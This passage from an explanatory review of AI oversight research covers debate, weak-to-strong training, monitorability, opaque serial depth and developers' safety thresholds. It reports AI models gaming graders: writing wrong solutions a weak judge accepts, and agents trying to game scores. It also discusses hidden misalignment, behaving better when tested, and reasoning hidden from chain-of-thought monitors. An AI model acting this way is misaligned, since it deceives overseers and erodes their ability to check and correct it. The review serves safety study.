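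Whether debate helped depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A developer can test both before using the method. The size of the capability gap does not explain the results, because debate helped greatly in the pair with the widest gap, where the debater solved five times as many puzzles as the judge. However, five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the successful pairs were also the most capable ones.

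The best oversight method may depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two advisers work through their disagreement together instead of arguing against each other. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, while two stronger groups of judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. This pattern appeared with only one of the two pairs of advisers.

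People may benefit from debate more than weaker AI models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked non-experts about little-known scientific and technological developments before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The non-experts' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy produced no improvement. Among AI judges tested without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance.

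The human result is less impressive than the gain suggests. Carro and colleagues had about half the participants start with a mistaken view of the topic, so there was a lot to correct, and 57.6% is not far above chance on a two-option question. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. No way of combining AI judges' votes improved accuracy significantly, which fits the earlier evidence that AI judges tend to make the same mistakes.

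Judges may face a basic limit. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) places it at verdicts that depend on distinctions the judge can't draw unaided. Similarly, a regulator under Ashby's law needs a sensor that can tell disturbances apart. Debate is an attempt to supply the distinctions the judge is missing.

### Training a strong model with a weak supervisor

Oversight also has to work during training, when a model learns from its overseer's judgements. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained strong models from the GPT-4 family on answers from much weaker ones. They measured success as the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

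gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling.

A student can do better than its supervisor because it may already have the relevant knowledge and only need to be shown which task to perform. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. Adding a training term that favored the student's own confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. But when the task was to predict which answers people prefer, as reward models do, students recovered only about 10%.

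Burns and colleagues also tried a training version of nested oversight, in which each model supervised a slightly larger one. It helped considerably on chess puzzles, where a wide gap between supervisor and student had hurt most. It helped a little on language tasks and not at all on predicting people's preferences. When the gap was wide, students often improved at first and then got worse as they learned their supervisor's mistakes. Gao and colleagues found a similar peak for reward models.

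In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed and tested training methods for one version of this problem over five days, at a cost of about $18,000. They recovered 97% of the gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had spent a week adjusting existing methods. The agents' best method also recovered 94% on mathematics, but only 47% on code.

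That is a large gain, but the student had only 4 billion parameters and its teacher half a billion. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they did not draw out the larger model's knowledge well enough. The agents could also submit as many attempts as they liked and have them scored against the correct answers. Someone supervising a model on problems that nobody can solve would have no such score to guide the search. Some agents tried to game even the score based on correct answers, and the researchers disqualified those entries.

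Debate has now been tested in training too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the simpler version of the experiment, the judge read only the proposed solution. The model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell.

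In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, and the judge read the critique before deciding. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for training on the correct answers. The peak was only slightly higher with the critic than without it, but accuracy stayed near the peak for much longer, which matters because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training. With an even weaker judge, the model learned to exploit the judge's errors sooner, but an extra round of debate made up for that.

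The method worked only after adjustment. In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. A 150-word limit fixed this but left the critic less room to explain difficult points. Kenton and colleagues expect a model trained with debate to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict the players. The capability gap was also modest, since the judge alone could solve 67% of the test problems.

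### Whether oversight can keep pace

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) define an *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight AI development needs and how much it gets. They give reasons this gap could shrink as AI models do more of the research. People freed from routine work could spend more time checking, and AI could provide better checking tools. Models also leave logs and written reasoning that are easier to audit than a person's thoughts, and they may eventually make fewer errors than people.

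Automating AI research could widen the gap between the oversight needed and the oversight done. Automated researchers produce more work per hour to review, and their results may be harder to understand. Companies may employ fewer people who know the systems in detail. If progress speeds up, each decision could also have larger consequences. Even if a company is able to do more oversight, it may decide not to pay for it.

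In the Elo model, the disagreement depends on whether the overseer or the overseen model gains more game points from each point of general ability. Suppose a developer keeps its trusted overseer a fixed distance behind the newest model in general ability, and oversight currently succeeds half the time. If the overseer gains half a game point for each point of general ability and the overseen model gains a whole one, then after both improve by 400 points in general ability, the overseer is 200 game points behind and succeeds 24% of the time. If the rates are reversed, it succeeds 76% of the time. The gap in general ability is the same in both cases, so keeping it constant is not enough to keep oversight working.

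In three of the four games that Engels and colleagues tested, the overseer had the steeper slope. This is good evidence that oversight can improve as models do, at least over the range they measured. Code was the exception, and a serious one, because AI models now write much of the code at AI companies. Elasky and colleagues found somewhat reassuring results for code, where a good critic helped one of their three judges.

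Theoretical work also supports optimism. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into so many hard parts that an honest opponent can't find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes that the opponent instead estimate how likely each part is to be true. An honest opponent can then defeat any incorrect argument. Correct arguments succeed reliably only if they are stable, which roughly means that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. The method may therefore fail to establish some true conclusions.

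The best evidence on the other side comes from experiments with people. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people to answer difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Showing them arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in those answers, including the incorrect ones.

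Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more optimistic experiment in which people working with a model did better than either alone. On factual questions, those who talked to the model for longer were less likely to be right. People working with the model may have done better partly because they answered when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, and there are fewer such things as models improve.

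These findings are compatible because the successful methods don't rely only on the overseer's own knowledge. For example, a critic can point to a line of code that fails, and a weak judge can check it. If nobody can check a claim, the judge has to decide whom to believe, and a more capable model may be more convincing. Oversight therefore seems more likely to keep pace with capability in programming and mathematics than in open-ended research or questions of judgement.

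Oversight is much easier to measure in subjects with known answers, since researchers need correct answers to tell whether an overseer was right. For other work, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies review how effective their past oversight was, including how many defects it missed. They rank this among the most laborious of their proposed measures, and it can count only the defects that someone eventually finds.

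## AI oversight that depends on what models cannot yet do

The overseers in these experiments had to judge a stronger model's work. Developers can avoid much of that burden while a model is too weak to do serious damage. The case that current models are safe relies heavily on such inability arguments. If an inability argument is sound, nobody has to know the model's aims or trust a monitor to catch it, because the model would fail if it tried to cause that damage.

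In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments for a model's safety into four kinds. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures are strong enough to stop it, that it is trustworthy enough not to cause one, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to need the later kinds as models became more powerful.

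### When an inability argument expires

Suppose a harmful act would take a skilled person *H* hours, and the longest task a model completes in tests takes *M* hours. The testers may have missed some of the model's skill, so let *u* be the factor by which they underestimate it. If the length of task that new models can complete doubles every τ months, the argument lasts for

τ log₂(*H* / *uM*) months

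With invented values of 40 hours for *H* and 5 hours for *M*, this gives:

| Underestimate (*u*) | Doubling time (τ) | Months until the argument expires |
|---|---|---|
| none (1) | 5 months | 15 |
| 2 | 5 months | 10 |
| 2 | 3 months | 6 |
| 4 | 3 months | 3 |

Task length is only a rough measure of skill, but in the example, small errors quickly use up the margin. Anthropic published its last two risk reports six months apart, in February and August 2026. If the next gap is the same, the argument in the last row would stop holding after three months.

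It is hard to determine how much tests underestimate a model's skill. A failed test shows that a model lacks a skill only if the testers gave it good tools and enough attempts, and if the model was trying. An argument that a model can't do something depends on an upper limit on its skill, and a passed test gives only a lower limit. According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), models have saturated the company's best task-based tests of AI research skill, so those tests can no longer show what the models can't do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that such capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

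OpenAI has used a similar argument in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. It said it did not yet have to show that monitoring could contain a misaligned model, because its models lacked long-range autonomy. It based that judgment on proxies such as Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely to be present across a model's behaviour, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic rates its safeguards as "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that appears only in some contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour.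 Once the claim about capabilities fails, the case therefore depends much more on Anthropic being right about its models' aims.

Anthropic's estimate of sabotage risk has risen. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, the company rated it "low".

METR reviewed the new rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If those methods would give a "low" rating even when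 the risk was higher, outsiders can learn very little from the rating.

Jurkovic and colleagues also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In separate tests, METR staff found new vulnerabilities in the internal monitoring systems of Anthropic and OpenAI.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR (2026) had already raised a related problem in an earlier review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6. A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better in tests than elsewhere, which weakens any assessment of its aims.

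METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, is its second review of the risk that AI models speed up AI research dangerously, and METR had much more access this time. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The threshold is of little use as a warning if experts with access to private data can't agree on whether models have crossed it.

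METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the matter. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Even researchers who had seen the redacted material were unsure how to interpret much of it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' safety claims are currently too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She thinks third parties should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, rather than audit companies' claims.

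### What current oversight relies on

Some safeguards also depend on what models cannot do. Reading a model's chain of thought works best if the model can't do its hard thinking outside it, and a test of its behaviour works best if the model can't recognise the test. In May 2026 AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, a survey of such dependencies by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues. It draws on the literature and on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profit groups, and concludes that the conditions current oversight depends on are likely to weaken unless developers act.

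UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* identifies more than twenty ways oversight could become harder. It groups what an overseer can observe into a model's internal activity, its chain of thought, its actions and its messages to other models. Existing methods largely work on today's models because these models reason in text, have limited ability to game tests and represent information internally in ways that people can partly interpret. Developers did not choose these properties as safety layers, and a new design could remove them. Since developers do not routinely track many of these properties, oversight could get worse without anyone noticing.

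The experts disagreed on four points, including whether *latent reasoning*, in which a model thinks in internal numbers that people can't read, will replace reasoning in text. They also disagreed about whether monitoring a model's actions and blocking suspicious ones will be enough to prevent harm. If it isn't, losing the chain of thought matters more, and developers need good evidence that a model is aligned before they release it.

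The experts also disagreed about how to get that evidence. Developers build *honeypots*, staged situations that give a model a chance to misbehave, but the experts differed over whether good behaviour in them means much. Developers can also train models to be honest or to make their reasoning clearer, but the experts did not agree on whether such training would still work in real use. These disagreements are connected, because someone who expects latent reasoning and distrusts honeypots has to rely heavily on monitoring actions.

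Interviews record only what experts expect, and experts can all share the same mistaken view. AISI has since tracked the relevant properties in its own pre-release tests of leading models. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties are weakening, as forecast, and some faster than AISI had anticipated. If several weaken at once, safety layers that look separate could fail for the same reason.

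### How far a model can reason without writing anything down

One of these properties can be calculated. Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, which produce text in small pieces called *tokens*. To produce each token, a transformer passes information up through a fixed stack of layers. It can't send a late layer's result back to an early one, except by writing a token and reading it on the next pass. A long chain of reasoning in which each step needs the previous step's result therefore has to go through the text.

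Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this argument into a number. They treat a model's computation as a *circuit*, a network of simple operations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The length of a path is the number of operations on it, and a circuit's depth is the length of its longest path. Many circuits can compute the same function *f*, so they take the shallowest:

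depth(*f*) = min over circuits *C* ( max over paths *P* in *C* ( length of *P* ) )

*Opaque serial depth* measures how many steps a model can take one after another without writing anything people can read. It is the greatest circuit depth between two readable points, so operations that run in parallel don't add to it. The circuit used to measure depth can't be enormously larger than the model, because otherwise a giant table of ready-made answers would make any model look shallow.

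Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the count with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output:

- In the first layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function that turns negative numbers into zero. That makes 2 steps.
- In the second layer, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights at the same time (1 step), adds the results in pairs (2 steps) and applies the function (1 step). That makes 4.
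- The output multiplies four numbers (1 step) and adds them (2 steps), which makes 3.

The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps. Widening both hidden layers from 4 to 1,024 units would add only 16 steps, because adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes 10 steps and adding 4 takes 2. The network would grow from 24 weights to over a million, but its depth would grow only from 9 to 25. This is why a model can become much larger without gaining much room for hidden step-by-step reasoning.

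For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, the count gives at most

11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*

where *T* is the number of tokens in the text. At the longest text the model accepts, 131,072 tokens, the logarithm is 17 and the bound is 11,662. Doubling the text would add only 20 steps. The figure is an upper bound because somebody might find a shallower circuit that does the same computation. It also counts tiny operations, so it does not mean that the model can have 11,662 thoughts in a row.

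Other designs scale very differently. Let *L* be the number of layers and *D* the width, the number of values that a layer holds for each token. A *recurrent* network passes its internal state directly from one token to the next, so a hidden path can run along the whole text. With latent reasoning, it can run through every layer again at each hidden thought. The example below uses 60 layers and a width of 4,096, leaves out constant factors, and assumes that nearly all the tokens in the last design are hidden thoughts:

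| Design | Depth grows in proportion to | 1,024 tokens | About a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with readable text | *L* (log *T* + log *D*) | 1,320 | 1,920 |
| Recurrent network | (*L* + *T*) log *D* | 13,008 | 12.6 million |
| Transformer with latent reasoning | *LT* (log *T* + log *D*) | 1.4 million | 2.0 billion |

Making the text about a thousand times longer increases the transformer's depth by less than half, but increases the recurrent network's depth almost a thousandfold. If a model can also store unreadable memories and build on them later, these quantities put no limit on its depth.

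### Whether the design can give an early warning

An engineer can calculate this bound before anyone trains the model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a program that does so in seconds and gives results about 28% higher than careful calculation by hand. Ariane 5's engineers had no such figure for the assumption that proved wrong, but an AI developer could use this one to learn that a proposed design would undermine chain-of-thought monitoring while switching to another would still cost little.

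The main difficulty is deciding what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can answer questions about a model's reasoning from the text, or asking what training rewarded the text for. Predicting human writing teaches a model to use words as people do. Training for correct answers also rewards wording that helps the model reach them, and a lot of this training could make the text less readable.

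Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, from the research organisation Redwood Research, avoid this judgement with a fixed rule. Text counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human material, and if the developer has not since added new kinds of token or repurposed the old ones. For a standard transformer, their version of the depth is roughly

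*L* (4 log₂ *D* + log₂ *T* + 17)

with each logarithm rounded up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and room for 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Making it eight times wider raises the depth to 5,880, while a thousand steps of latent reasoning raise it to over 5 million. Among open models that reason in text, Sheffield and colleagues found none above 17,000 and only slow growth over recent years.

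Because the rule is fixed, it ignores what later training does to the text. A model's depth by this measure stays the same if its reasoning turns into gibberish during training, or if developers train it to fit several steps of reasoning into a single pass. Depth also shows only how much hidden reasoning a design allows, and nobody knows how much a model would need to plan something harmful.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a difficult case for the depth measure. Its chain of thought is substantially less useful for monitoring than that of earlier OpenAI models, yet the company's chief scientist said that the depth of its computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The cause is unclear. Sheffield and colleagues think a deeper design may have contributed, since Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it. If depth was responsible, a small increase can make monitoring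 much less useful, and a threshold set for the thousandfold increases of latent reasoning would not have detected it. If depth was not responsible, the measure did not capture the cause. A low depth therefore does not show that monitoring works, though a very high one is a good reason to expect problems with monitoring. Developers would also have to measure readability directly, as Sheffield and colleagues recommend.

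### The lines that developers have drawn

The table compares the thresholds in version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework:

| Developer | What it assesses | What must change past a line |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with biological and chemical weapons, automation of AI research, harm from misaligned models | Anthropic must explain the risk and its safeguards in a risk report |
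| OpenAI | Skill in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | At "High", safeguards before release. At "Critical", safeguards during development too, which halts until OpenAI has specified them |
| Google DeepMind | Skills useful for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, automation of AI research, ability to undermine human control | A review must find the remaining risk acceptable before release, and for AI research also before large-scale internal use |

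OpenAI's framework has the firmest written consequence, and Anthropic's used to have a comparable one. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that version 3 of Anthropic's framework dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic also revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons before the August report. A developer may have good reason to replace a badly defined threshold, but outsiders can't rely on a threshold as a limit if the developer can move it as models approach it.

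Most of these lines are set by what a model can do, without reference to the layer that is supposed to contain it. Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to stating when a particular layer stops working. At one level, a model reasons well enough to get around basic oversight, and the company proposes automated monitoring of the model's chain of thought. At the next level, that monitoring is no longer enough, and the company leaves the remedy to future research. Leveson recommends writing down assumptions of this kind, although nobody has shown how to measure exactly when a model reaches the second level.

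Developers have also changed their practices because of incidents rather than thresholds. After several cases of models misbehaving in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety, according to Cotra. As with the Therac-25, people discovered a limit by watching a system in use.

### Perplexity as a shared limit

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web, companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the *N* tokens that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity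 is

exp( −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N* )

Perplexity is the exponential of the pretraining loss, so the two always rise and fall together. If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three tokens, its perplexity is 4, which means it is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Perplexity has advantages as a limit because it changes smoothly and can be measured during training, before the finished model can do anything. It also has no pass mark, so it would avoid the saturation problem with Anthropic's research tests. Companies would have to agree on a secret set of test texts. They would also need a common unit, because their models split text into tokens differently.

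Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models improved for years while their loss hardly moved, which supports his first objection. A company could stay within the limit for years and still build a much stronger model.

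The push towards reinforcement learning could also make chains of thought harder to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect this effect if developers significantly scale up training that rewards correct answers. If they are right, a limit on perplexity alone could weaken one of the safeguards that companies would rely on to pass that limit. Combining perplexity with direct tests of skill and readability would reduce this problem, but it would bring back the testing difficulties that perplexity was meant to avoid.

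A limit on the computing used in training would not be a simple replacement. Kaplan reported that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

### Whether evidence from weaker models carries over

All of these measures rely on experience with existing models. In its August report, Anthropic cites this experience as one reason to think that hidden misalignment is unlikely in newer models. The inference is reasonable if each model is only a little stronger than the last and is trained in a similar way. Problems such as reward hacking appeared first in weak models, where researchers could study them cheaply. Some measurements also extrapolate well, such as the curve Gao and colleagues fitted for reward models. As long as current models show little sign of colluding, developers can have them monitor one another and their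 successors.

The main objection to Anthropic's argument, which Anthropic lists among its limitations, is that the relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because nobody knows whether AI that improves AI will suddenly produce far more powerful systems. The capability-gap curves for oversight could also miss such a change, since they cover only a modest range of models.

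Evidence about a model's aims is harder to extend to more capable models than evidence about its skill. A clean record is evidence about a weak model's aims because the model would probably get caught if it wanted to deceive its developers. But a strong model that wanted to deceive them might produce the same clean record as an honest one.

Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose a training method has a 10% chance of producing hidden bad aims, and tests would expose those aims in 90% of weak models but only 20% of strong ones. If a weak model passes, the chance that it has bad aims falls to

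(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

If a strong model passes and developers know nothing else, the chance falls only to 8.2%. If they can assume it has the same aims as the weak model before it, the chance is about 0.9%. That assumption makes a ninefold difference, while the strong model's own test results hardly matter.

People who trust this assumption can point to similar data and training methods. Sceptics reply that a model may acquire new aims during longer training, or may start to act on old ones once it is skilled enough to succeed. Researchers can test part of this by training hidden bad aims into models at several levels of capability and measuring how often their tests detect those aims. If detection falls steadily as capability grows, developers could use the trend to estimate roughly when to stop relying on those tests. But aims that arise by themselves may be easier or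 harder to find than planted ones.
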